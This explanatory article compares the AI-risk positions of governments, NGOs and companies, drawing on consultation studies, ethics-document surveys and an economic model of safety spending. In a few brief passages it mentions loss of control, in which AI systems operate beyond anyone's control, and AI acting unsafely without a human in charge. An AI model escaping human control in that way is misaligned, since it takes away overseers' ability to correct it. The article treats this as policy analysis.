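# Why public bodies and NGOs take stronger positions on AI risk than companies do

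## What makes one position on AI risk stronger than another

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence, or somebody using it, does serious harm. Governments, international organisations, campaign groups and the companies that build AI take public positions on it in draft laws, reports, speeches and answers to official questionnaires. Governments and non-profit groups usually ask for firmer action than the companies do. The largest exception came in September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development and the US president dismissed such fears as exaggerated.

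A position on AI risk can be stronger in several ways, such as predicting worse harm or demanding stricter rules, so which of two positions is stronger depends on what one measures. One organisation might predict disaster and ask for almost nothing, while another describes a small, everyday harm and demands a law with fines.

### Public bodies, NGOs and companies

Public bodies are governments, parliaments, regulators, public agencies and intergovernmental organisations. Their powers differ widely. A parliament can pass a law and a regulator can fine a company for breaking it, while the United Nations and the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a forum of mostly wealthy states) can mostly only make recommendations. The European Union is an exception among international bodies because its member states have given it the power to make law that binds companies directly.

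Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) are non-profit organisations independent of government. Rights groups focus on discrimination and surveillance, consumer groups on products that deceive or injure buyers, and labour groups on jobs and workplace monitoring. AI safety groups mostly worry about catastrophes caused by the most capable systems. Professional associations, such as those for engineers, are also NGOs. These groups' priorities differ so much that they often have no common position on a given bill.

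Among companies, frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Far more firms build products on those models or use them, for example to sort job applications. Trade associations speak for many firms.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) sorts the senders of 2,664 comments to US federal agencies about AI into six types: individuals, civil society organisations, trade associations and coalitions, businesses, universities, and government bodies. For organisations, it relies on the official US code for their main economic activity. Other researchers can repeat this procedure, but the code records what an organisation does, not who funds it, and funding matters when an organisation's type is unclear.

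Universities take the mildest positions on AI risk. Most are non-profit and many are public, but Tran and colleagues cite earlier work documenting that AI companies fund some university research and sponsor academic events. So it seems safest to count universities separately.

Public benefit corporations, whose legal form lets them pursue goals besides profit, are a harder case. Anthropic is one. The form doesn't limit what investors can earn, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints the company's whole board and held 26% of its shares when the change took effect. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the rest. At that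 point, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also to sit on the company's board. Before the change, the consumer group Public Citizen had called the non-profit "little more than a rubber stamp", according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. The Foundation's wealth now rises and falls with the company's value.

Companies fund some non-profits. The Frontier Model Forum, which works on safety practices for advanced AI, is legally a non-profit. But Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* states that member firms fund it through fees, that their representatives make up its board, and that it does not lobby. In mid-2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In such cases, control and funding are a better guide to what kind of body an organisation is than its legal form. By that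 test, the Forum is an industry body, and OpenAI and Anthropic are companies.

### Three families of risk

Organisations that talk about "AI risk" often mean quite different harms.

Some harms from AI are already occurring, including discrimination, surveillance and fraud. The European Commission gives the example of a person who misses out on a job or a public benefit after an AI system assesses their application. Often nobody can find out why the system reached its result, which makes it hard to tell whether the person was treated unfairly. Surveillance harms include the mass scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that criminals' use of AI for scams and blackmail is well documented, but that good figures on how common it is are lacking.

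Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause damage on a very large scale, such as by making a biological weapon or launching a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the developers' tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate beyond anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. This does not require a malicious user. In February 2026, they judged that AI systems lacked the abilities to cause such a situation but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

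The kind of evidence available varies between families of AI risk. Researchers can count the victims of fraud, but for loss of control they rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Sceptics and believers can draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment.

Bengio and colleagues group risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Fraud and biological weapons both count as malicious use because somebody intends the harm. The 2026 edition of their report also covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered. Such choices matter when comparing positions, because a rights group and a safety group can both sound very worried about AI while worrying about almost entirely different harms.

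### The EU AI Act, consultations and voluntary commitments

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses and imposes duties on makers and users of riskier systems and on developers of general-purpose models. It adds no new rules for the great majority of systems, such as spam filters. The European Commission counts nine banned practices, including social scoring and "nudification" apps, though the ban on the apps does not take effect until December 2026. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order corrections and impose fines. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

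In a public consultation, a public body publishes a plan or a set of questions and invites anyone to respond before it decides. Most EU consultations run for 12 weeks, according to the European Commission's *Comment on EU policy and law*. In the United States, an agency that proposes a rule must generally invite comments and must consider them, but it need not agree with any of them. Because people and organisations decide for themselves whether to respond, a consultation is not an opinion poll. In the Australian consultation that *Lost in Translation* (2025) examines, individuals sent 36% of the responses and firms about 24%, and the mix varied significantly across the three countries in that study.

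A voluntary commitment is a promise that no law requires a company to make and that a public authority cannot punish it for breaking. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such plans are self-regulation, meaning the company writes the rules and can change or drop them. Some voluntary codes are more closely tied to the law. For example, developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help meet duties that the AI Act imposes anyway. The survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes a voluntary code only if following it creates a formal presumption that a company is meeting a legal duty already in force.

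### Five measures of strength

**Severity** is how serious a harm an organisation warns of, from lost money to the deaths of millions. **Range** is how many kinds of harm it covers. A group that warns only about loss of control can describe extreme harm but cover a narrow range, while a consumer group often covers a wide range of less severe harms.

**Bindingness** is the legal force of the remedy a position calls for, which ranges from self-regulation to rules that a public authority can enforce with penalties. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes a five-point scale that includes an item on legal force. On that item, the EU AI Act gets a 5, and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which is official guidance without penalties, gets a 2. The paper adds that such guidance can describe good practice more clearly than a broadly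 worded statute, so a detailed document does not necessarily have much legal force. Binding rules also vary in what they demand, and a duty to report is a lighter burden than a duty to obtain permission. The frontier AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

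Bindingness is an incomplete measure of a position's strength. A voluntary moratorium scores zero on it, even though a moratorium, meaning a halt to some activity for a set time or until stated conditions are met, is about as drastic a remedy as anyone proposes.

When the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive, the **burden of proof** lies on the developer if the model has to wait, and on whoever thinks it dangerous if it can go on sale anyway. The AI Act will require sellers of high-risk systems to assess risks and document their systems before those systems reach the market. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a different approach in a draft by US Senate negotiators, which would give the federal government the power to block unsafe models. That power is weaker than a licensing requirement if officials must first show that the model is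 dangerous.

The last measure is **who pays for harm**: the developer, the injured person, an insurer or the public. This is easy to overlook because a proposal can name a responsible authority and describe inspections in detail without giving an injured person any way to claim compensation. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore ask for separate evidence on liability and redress.

Real documents score high on some measures and low on others. The *International AI Safety Report* describes very grave harms and recommends no policy, so it can be scored on severity and range but not on the other three measures. Support for a bill, or opposition to it, doesn't reliably show how strong a position is either. In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives proposed a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would set national rules for AI companies and override many state laws on AI.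 Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), but they can't all have wanted the same alternative. Roll Call (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but objected to overriding the states. Coding him simply as "against" would leave out both what he supported and why he objected.

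### A worked example: testing before release

Take two invented statements about testing AI before its release. A frontier developer might have written this warning:

> Within ten years, AI could help a small group start a pandemic, or could escape human control altogether. We urge every developer to test its most capable models for these dangers before release and to publish the results.

A consumer group might have written this licence demand:

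> Software that ranks job applicants sometimes passes over qualified people because of their age or sex. Companies should need a licence to release such software, and should get one only by showing in independent tests that the software treats applicants equally. Those that release it without one should pay heavy fines.

A simple scale from 0 to 2 is enough to compare them.

| Measure | 0 | 1 | 2 | Warning | Licence demand |
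|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Inconvenience or small losses | Serious harm to individuals | Mass death or worse | 2 | 1 |
| Range | One kind of harm | Several kinds, but not all three families | All three families | 1 | 0 |
| Bindingness | Voluntary | Legal duty without penalties | Legal duty with penalties | 0 | 2 |
| Burden of proof | Nobody can stop a release in advance | An authority can stop a release by showing danger | The developer must show safety first | 0 | 2 |
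| Who pays | The victim, or no mention | The developer pays fines but owes victims nothing | The developer compensates victims | 0 | 1 |

The one doubtful score is the 1 given to the licence demand on who pays. The fine is for not having a licence and goes to the state, so an applicant wrongly rejected by licensed software gets nothing. A stricter scorer would give the demand a 0.

The licence demand scores 6 in total and the warning scores 3, but these totals count every measure equally. If severity counts *w* times as much as each other measure, the warning scores 2*w* + 1 and the licence demand scores *w* + 5, which are equal when *w* = 4. Anyone who thinks severity matters more than four times as much as each other measure will rank the warning first, and arithmetic cannot prove them wrong. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents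 a scoring tool for AI policy that has the same problem. Its safety and security score gives testing a weight of 25% and whistleblower protection 10%, and the paper describes such weights as contested judgements. The scores are also only ranks. The step from serious harm to mass death is not the same size as the step from guidance to a fine, even if both add the same number of points. The five separate scores are therefore more informative than the total.

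A stronger position is not necessarily more correct. If an AI-assisted pandemic is likely within ten years, the warning is correct but voluntary tests are too weak a response. If the hiring software makes fewer mistakes than human recruiters, the demand for a licence is strong but possibly harmful, since it would keep a better method off the market. Carvão and colleagues note that badly designed rules can suppress innovation and entrench the largest firms. Weak positions also carry risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

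## How large the difference is in documents and consultations

Researchers have compared companies, NGOs and public bodies by scoring what they publish and how they answer official questionnaires. Companies usually take the weaker position. They cover fewer harms than NGOs, express less concern and want looser rules. The difference is moderate, though. In a 2020 EU consultation, which offers the best survey data, it was between half and three quarters of a point on a five-point scale, and companies on average still rated mandatory requirements as important. The position of public bodies is less clear, because most of the studies either leave them out or mix them with other groups.

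### Ethics documents from 2016 to 2019

*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) compares 112 documents from 25 countries on how people ought to develop and use AI. Governments and intergovernmental organisations wrote 54 of them, NGOs 32 and companies 26. The collection contains principles, guidelines and national strategies, but no laws, speeches or ordinary academic papers. The NGO group includes universities, whose documents resembled those of NGOs more than those of governments or firms.

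The team drew up a list of 25 ethical topics, such as privacy, inequality and misinformation. For each topic, a document got 0 if it didn't mention the topic, 1 if it mentioned it only in passing and 2 if it discussed it in substance. Two people scored every document separately and then settled their disagreements. The scoring did not penalize short documents, so one clear sentence about privacy in a one-page code could get a 2.

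Breadth is the number of topics a document touches on. Depth is its average score across all 25 topics, with missing topics scored as zero.

| | Public bodies | NGOs | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Breadth (topics out of 25) | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Depth (0 to 2) | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Share applying a particular law to AI | More than half | One in three | One in five |
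| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |

Company documents covered about a quarter fewer topics than those of the other two groups. This mostly explains their lower average depth score, because every missing topic lowers the average. The average company document covered 12 of 25 topics, or 48%. Dividing the companies' average depth score of 0.76 by 0.48 gives about 1.6 for the topics they did cover. The same calculation for public bodies gives about 1.5, so companies that took up a topic discussed it roughly as fully as public bodies did. Schiff and colleagues did a similar check and found averages of around 1.5 to 1.63 for all three sectors.

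Length is a more difficult problem. Company documents were about a third as long as the others (14 pages against 39), so they had less room to cover the 25 topics. Schiff and colleagues accept that length could explain some of their findings, but reply that an organisation chooses how much to publish about its ethics. That's fair, but a firm might write less because it cares less or because it is writing for customers who won't read 40 pages, and the averages don't show which reason applies.

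The documents differ more in their attention to law than in their topics. This is weak evidence about support for binding rules, since a document can examine a law closely in order to argue against it. Many of the government documents were meant to prepare for regulation, so they could be expected to discuss the law. Companies wrote more about complying with existing laws and about their own internal practices.

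Public bodies and NGOs also drafted their documents more openly than companies did. About three quarters of the public documents came from a process at least partly open to outsiders, and half came from a highly participatory one, with workshops, public comments or several rounds of revision. The proportions for NGOs were similar. About three quarters of the company documents came from a single organisation or a small closed group. The scorers relied on what each document disclosed, so a firm that consulted widely but didn't mention it would count as closed. Documents with closed drafting tended to cover fewer topics, but Schiff and colleagues don't regard the correlation as proof of causation.

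All three sectors gave most attention to the same five topics: social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability. They differed more on other topics. Companies gave relatively high priority to trust and to problems that engineers can claim to fix, such as biased algorithms. NGOs paid more attention than companies to accountability, hostile uses of AI and misinformation.

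Public bodies stressed unemployment and economic growth more than anyone else, but did not give correspondingly more attention to inequality or human rights. Many stated openly that their main aim was innovation and national competitiveness, and treated ethics as a side issue or even an obstacle. When they discussed job losses, they often recommended going ahead with automation and retraining the workers. A government strategy can therefore score high on breadth without expressing particular concern about AI, so the figure of 16.6 topics should not be read as a count of warnings.

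One of the 25 topics combined existential threats (dangers to humanity's survival) with artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's), and it was among the least covered. Most documents that raised it described the danger as uncertain or unrealistic, and the two examples that Schiff and colleagues cite are government publications, one American from 2016 and one Austrian from 2018. The study is therefore about current and near-term harms, and it can't show which sector took catastrophe more seriously because almost no documents discussed it.

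### The EU consultation of 2020

A questionnaire avoids the problem of document length, since everyone answers the same questions. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) uses replies to the European Commission's 2020 consultation, held a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Of the 1,216 replies, Tallberg and colleagues excluded 460 that didn't identify the sender, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU. That left 505, of which 201 came from firms and business associations, 109 from NGOs and consumer organisations, 85 from academic institutions and 110 from a mixed group labelled "other".

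Respondents rated the importance of six concerns about AI from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). They used the same scale to rate six mandatory requirements that a future law might contain. The researchers averaged the first six ratings into a score for concern and the other six into a score for strict rules.

Businesses scored 3.92 on concern, compared with 4.39 for academic institutions, 4.60 for NGOs and 4.57 for the "other" group. On strict rules, businesses scored 4.18, academic institutions 4.54, NGOs 4.72 and the "other" group 4.76. In this consultation at least, businesses were the mildest group, and academic institutions scored well above them but below NGOs.

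The scores come from a linear regression, which in this case is simple. It takes academic institutions as a baseline and estimates how far the average of every other group lies from it:

concern = 4.39 − 0.47 × business + 0.21 × NGO + 0.18 × other

Each group name equals 1 if the respondent belongs to that group and 0 if not, so a business gets 4.39 − 0.47 = 3.92. The margins of error allow for similar answers from organisations in the same country. The differences between businesses and every other group are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in concern between NGOs and academic institutions could be. Adding controls for a country's wealth, population, corruption and democracy did not substantially change the results.

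The type of organisation explains about 19% of the variation in concern. That is a fairly large share for a survey, but there is still a lot of disagreement within each group.

Businesses and NGOs differed by 0.68 points on concern and 0.54 on strict rules, on a scale with a range of four points. On both scores, businesses were closer to the NGOs than to the middle of the scale. The averages below, derived from the regression estimates in the study's appendix, compare the groups question by question.

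| Question | Business | NGO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worries about AI** | | | |
| It may endanger safety | 4.02 | 4.64 | 0.62 |
| It may breach fundamental rights | 4.30 | 4.81 | 0.51 |
| It may discriminate | 4.24 | 4.75 | 0.51 |
| It may act in ways nobody can explain | 3.84 | 4.48 | 0.64 |
| It may make compensation harder to get | 3.55 | 4.52 | 0.97 |
| It is not always accurate | 3.57 | 4.29 | 0.72 |
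| **Mandatory requirements** | | | |
| Quality of training data | 4.12 | 4.73 | 0.61 |
| Keeping records and data | 4.11 | 4.58 | 0.47 |
| Information on a system's purpose | 4.26 | 4.76 | 0.50 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 4.25 | 4.66 | 0.41 |
| Human oversight | 4.05 | 4.80 | 0.75 |
| Clear liability and safety rules | 4.36 | 4.84 | 0.48 |

Businesses scored lower on all twelve questions, so no single item drives the result.

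Every group gave high scores, but NGOs' scores were so close to 5 that the scale had little room to show how much more they wanted, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. Respondents also didn't have to weigh benefits against drawbacks, so a firm could rate human oversight as very important and still oppose any particular rule requiring it. The groups disagreed more in their written comments. A trade association for computer and communications firms warned that strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it wasn't at fault, would have "a chilling effect on innovation". PICUM, an NGO that works on the rights of undocumented migrants, rejected self-regulation and wanted outside evaluators to check compliance.

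Tallberg and colleagues also expected a wider gap in countries with a stronger AI industry, where firms have more to gain and NGOs have already met more of the problems. To test this, they used each country's score on the commercial part of the Global AI Index, which reflects things like AI start-ups, investment and listed companies. They then let the difference between businesses and all other respondents vary with that score. For concern, the estimate is:

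gap = 0.30 + 0.06 × index score

At an index score of 0, the gap in predicted concern between businesses and the others is about 0.3, which is too small to distinguish from zero. At a score of 10 it is about 0.9, because predicted concern falls from about 4.1 to 3.8 among businesses and rises from about 4.4 to 4.7 among the others. On strict rules, the predicted gap grows from about 0.2 to 0.8 over the same range, but this growth is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Tallberg and colleagues count both results as support for their theory. The result on concern is reasonably good evidence for it, and the result on rules is suggestive.

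The study has two limits that matter for comparing frontier developers with governments. First, only 52 of the 201 businesses worked in technology. They wanted rules about as strict as other businesses did (4.06 against 4.22), but few of them can have been frontier developers, because this was 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT made general-purpose models famous. Second, the "other" group combines public authorities with trade unions and respondents who ticked "other". Its score of 4.76 on strict rules is the highest of any group, but it can't be taken as the view of governments, because the published averages don't show whether the authorities or the unions raised it.

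*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) compares organisations' survey answers with their written comments in the EU consultations of 2020 and 2021. For the 348 submissions that contained both, a large language model rated the concern expressed in the text. Five runs of the model gave almost identical ratings, but these barely matched the same organisations' survey answers. The correlation was 0.03 for safety and 0.18 for rights, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

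Business associations sounded more worried in their texts than in their survey answers, while for public authorities and several non-business groups the difference was smaller or reversed. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat this as proof of insincerity, and the model may have picked up how prominent a worry was in the text, while respondents rated how strong it was in the survey. Still, any study that infers positions from public text may well make businesses look more worried than they report being, and so understate the gap between them and other groups.

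### The US consultation of 2025

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what to include in its AI Action Plan, a statement of federal priorities, and received 10,068 comments. According to NITRD, the federal programme for networking and information technology research, the request was about sustaining American dominance in AI and making sure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper companies. The EU had asked in its questionnaire how important mandatory requirements were. The wording therefore invited complaints about regulation in the American consultation and support for it in the European one. If companies and NGOs differ in the same direction in both, the wording is unlikely to be the reason.

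The comments differ in the same direction. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of them closely and used a language model to classify the whole set. Among those 45, technology companies mostly asked for voluntary standards and a national framework that would override state laws. IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory third-party audits. True Ventures, a firm that invests in start-ups, opposed making developers pay for harm others do with their models.

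Rights groups and professional associations wanted nearly the opposite. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an American coalition, asked for legally enforceable bias audits. A policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery asked for remedies for people harmed by AI systems. Companies rarely mentioned algorithmic discrimination.

Anthropic was the main exception among the companies. It argued that the government should require developers to test AI systems for critical national security risks if there is evidence that the systems pose them. Carvão and colleagues found hardly any other advocacy for safety in the industry's comments. They also found that companies disagreed on many other issues, including whether the US should restrict exports of open models, which anyone can download. Investors in start-ups were more hostile to regulation than established firms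 like Microsoft and IBM were.

The larger, automated part of the study is less useful for comparing companies with NGOs. It sorts the senders into 16 large technology companies, 249 smaller ones (including investors) and 9,318 members of "civil society". That last group includes trade associations, governments and companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo, but consists mostly of private individuals. According to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress, about 93% of all comments came from individuals. Most of those were very short and negative, and around 95% concerned copyright. The "civil society" results therefore reflect the views of individuals, many of them worried about artists, more than those of NGOs.

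The model also discarded 485 comments as unserious, vague or off-topic. One of them called AI a "huckster scam" with no place in America's future. Leaving such comments out of an analysis of policy proposals is reasonable, but it also removes some of the strongest opposition.

IFP separated organisations from individuals, which makes its comparison cleaner. It extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 organisations and sorted them by topic. Advocacy groups focused on ethics, civil rights, data and intellectual property, while frontier developers focused on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. The differences between types of organisation were moderate overall. Silence on a topic also does not necessarily mean opposition to it, since a company that had been told the government wanted less regulation may have chosen to give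 its views on civil rights elsewhere.

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, studied the same comments using software that groups words that tend to occur together into topics. They found a different division, between individuals, who wrote mostly about the impact of AI on life, and all the other groups, from universities to companies, which were more concerned with the development of AI. NGOs and companies may therefore be closer to each other than to private citizens in the topics they raise, but they can still take opposing positions on those topics. For example, an NGO and a company could both write about AI development, with the NGO asking for audits and the company for fewer of them.

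In its own plan, published in July 2025, the government took a weaker position than many of the organisations it had consulted, and probably a weaker one than some of the companies. Karakanta and colleagues conclude that the plan mostly reflects the concerns of the private sector. IAPP's *AI in every home*, from an association of privacy professionals, reaches a similar view from an analysis of 755 comments from organisations. Many of them had asked for safeguards on high-risk uses of AI, and even some that shared the administration's wish for faster development saw a need for some safeguards, but the plan included almost none.

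### Risk lists in company and government policies

The results of a study of actual policies partly conflict with those of Schiff and colleagues. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares eight government policies from the EU, the US and China with 16 policies from nine AI developers. The researchers read every document line by line, recorded every risk mentioned, and grouped the resulting 314 risks into 45 broader categories.

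Governments tended to name broad risks to society, while companies were often more specific. Company policies also covered dangers that government documents missed, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. The policies of DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each touched on more than 70% of the 45 categories. This coverage is broader than the study of ethics documents alone would suggest.

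The kind of document explains much of this. The company policies in the comparison are rules that customers must follow when using a model, such as a ban on using a chatbot to write malware. These rules are also mostly self-regulation, and OpenAI's became more general between 2023 and 2024. A long list of forbidden uses is sensible, but we can infer little from it about what the company would accept from a regulator.

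Government policies can change quickly too. One of the American documents in the comparison was President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked.

The sample also favours companies with detailed policies. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba because their policies were too general to add any new categories. It also leaves out the plans in which developers describe how they would handle dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Companies write most about catastrophe in those plans, so the comparison does not measure severity.

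Even within these lists, companies gave more attention to misuse by customers than to harm the AI might cause by itself. The 16 company policies form 13 sets. More than ten of those sets addressed attacks on the security of computer systems, but only six explicitly addressed AI that operates unsafely without a human in charge.

A longer list isn't always better. DeepSeek, the only one of the nine to offer services in the EU, the US and China, had the most comprehensive list. But guarding against some of the risks that Chinese rules push companies to address, such as "subverting state power", amounts to censorship.

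### The gap on each measure of strength

The difference in **range** has the most evidence behind it. In statements of principle, companies cover about a quarter fewer topics than NGOs or public bodies, and in the US comments they mostly left out discrimination and civil rights. Their rules for customers are an exception and can be very detailed. Overall, companies name many ways other people might misuse AI, but fewer ways the industry itself might harm the public.

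Evidence on severity is poor. The EU questionnaire asked respondents how important a worry was, not how much damage they expected. Someone can regard inaccurate software as a very important problem without expecting it to kill anyone. None of the questions mentioned mass death or loss of control. The ethics documents mostly left out such dangers, and the comparison of policies excluded the company documents that discuss them. These studies therefore don't show whether frontier developers describe graver dangers than governments do.

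Companies want less **binding regulation** than NGOs do, but they still want some. All six requirements in the EU questionnaire were mandatory, and businesses rated each above 4 out of 5, though their written comments leaned towards fewer requirements and more self-regulation. The US comments point the same way but have no scores, so they can't show whether the gap has grown since 2020. The companies' most common request in the US, a federal law that overrides state laws, is also hard to classify because it would remove some binding rules and may or may not replace them.

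No study measures the **burden of proof** directly, but the US comments contain a few hints. Andreessen Horowitz, another investor in start-ups, wanted the government to punish actual misuse and opposed rules based on speculative fears, which would leave the burden on whoever thinks a system is dangerous. Even Anthropic's proposal for compulsory testing was conditional on evidence of critical risks, which is a weaker demand than asking developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. However, a few quotations from a sample the researchers picked by hand can't establish what companies in general want.

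For **who pays for harm**, the evidence comes from two questions in the EU survey. The largest of the twelve gaps, 0.97 points, was over the worry that AI might make it harder for injured people to get compensation. When the same organisations rated "clear liability and safety rules", the gap was only half as large, and businesses gave that requirement their highest score of the six. Both sides can want clear rules for different reasons. An NGO may hope they make it easier to sue, while a company may hope they limit what it could owe. The True Ventures comment from 2025 fits that reading, though it is only one comment.

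The studies give much better evidence for NGOs taking stronger positions than companies than for public bodies doing so. Businesses and NGOs answered the same questions in 2020, and NGOs took the stronger position on every one. For public bodies, the only scores on a common scale come from the 54 documents that Schiff and colleagues read, all from 2019 or earlier. Those scores measure how many topics governments covered and how closely they discussed the law. None of the studies tests whether the positions are well founded, and most don't cover the evidence that organisations offer for them, which Tran and colleagues examine in comments to US agencies.

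## Who profits from AI and who bears the harm

Companies have a financial reason to want looser rules on AI than NGOs do, because they earn much of the profit from AI while other people bear much of the harm. Tallberg and colleagues predicted the gap in the EU consultation by assuming only that businesses mainly pursue profit and other groups mainly pursue other goals. They found a wider gap in countries with strong AI sectors. Economists have a more precise version of this argument, which also predicts when companies will take precautions voluntarily and when NGOs may ask for too much.

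### Externalities

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. A factory that pollutes a river, for example, saves the cost of treating its waste, while the people downstream get dirty water. The owners may know exactly how much damage they do, but they have little financial reason to stop because the damage doesn't appear in their accounts.

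When an employer uses hiring software, the developer earns a fee and the employer saves time, but a good applicant whom the software rejects can miss out on a job. The applicant was never a customer, so they can't switch to another product.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. Customers who get hurt stop buying, which gives companies some commercial reason to prevent the first kind. They have much less commercial reason to prevent the second kind, so the law has to deter them instead. Chatbots that make up facts mostly annoy paying customers, so Trout expects developers to work hard on that problem even if no rule requires it. He expects much less effort to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly hurt third parties.

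Some externalities are benefits. If an AI model helps to discover a medicine, the model's developer collects only part of the medicine's value, and patients get much of the rest. A company will be too willing to release a product if it ignores harm to others, but may be too reluctant if it can't charge for all the benefits.

### A model of safety spending

A simple model shows how much an externality can matter. A developer decides how much to spend on safety before it releases a product. If it spends nothing, there is a probability *p* of an accident that does harm *H*. Spending an amount *s* lowers the probability to *p*·exp(−*ks*), where *k* measures how effective the spending is. The developer ends up paying for a fraction *L* of the harm, which is its harm share. Its expected cost is

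*s* + *L*·*p*·*H*·exp(−*ks*)

The first term is the safety spending and the second is what the developer can expect to pay for an accident. Spending more raises the first and lowers the second. The total is lowest when one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected payments, which happens at

*s* = ln(*k*·*p*·*L*·*H*)/*k*

If this is negative, the developer does best to spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar. Society as a whole bears all of the harm, no matter who pays, so its best level of spending is the same formula with *L* = 1. As long as both amounts are positive, the gap between them is

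ln(1/*L*)/*k*

In this example with invented numbers, an accident has a 10% chance of happening without safety spending and would cause $10 billion in harm. Each extra $1 million of safety spending removes about 1% of the remaining risk (*k* = 0.01 per $1 million).

| Harm share | Safety spending | Remaining chance of an accident | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
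| 1 (society) | $230 million | 1% | $100 million | $330 million |
| 0.5 | $161 million | 2% | $200 million | $361 million |
| 0.1 | $0 | 10% | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |

A developer that pays for half the harm spends about 30% less on reducing it than would be best for society, which leaves society only slightly worse off. If the developer pays for only a tenth, it spends nothing, because its first $1 million would reduce the expected harm by about $10 million but save the developer only about $1 million, no more than it spent.

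The formula for the gap does not include *p* or *H*, so a company and an NGO could agree completely on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about how much to do about it. A company that warns of disaster while resisting a costly rule isn't necessarily lying about the danger.

A developer's spending on safety depends on the probability of an accident, *p*, multiplied by the harm the developer has to pay for, *L*. A company that underestimates the probability by half will therefore spend as little as one that estimates it correctly but pays for only half the harm. Outsiders who see low spending can't tell whether the company is leaving others to pay for the harm or is too optimistic. Trout thinks overconfidence is common among AI developers because the industry is young and has many start-ups.

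The exact amounts depend on the shape of the curve, which is an assumption. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a different curve, in which each doubling of safety-training data removes a fixed fraction of the avoidable accidents. The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed a curve with the same mathematical form in 2002 for spending on computer security. Tsoy also reports that a developer may spend too little on safety, but for accidents much smaller than the $10 billion disaster in the example.

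### Why developers pay for only part of the harm

A company's owners have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. The company itself can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it couldn't pay the full damages a court might award. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), following the economist Steven Shavell, explains that such a company has no financial reason to care about damage beyond its assets.

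In the example, a developer with assets of $5 billion has a harm share of at most 0.5. AIUC, a company that insures AI, estimates that an AI catastrophe would do roughly $100 billion of direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. If the accident in the example did $100 billion of harm, society would want $461 million of safety spending instead of $230 million. The developer would still want $161 million, because it can't lose more than its $5 billion. So the gap in the model is widest for the largest disasters.

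There is good evidence from other industries that companies take less care when they couldn't pay for the harm they cause. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found this, and also found that compulsory insurance can help.

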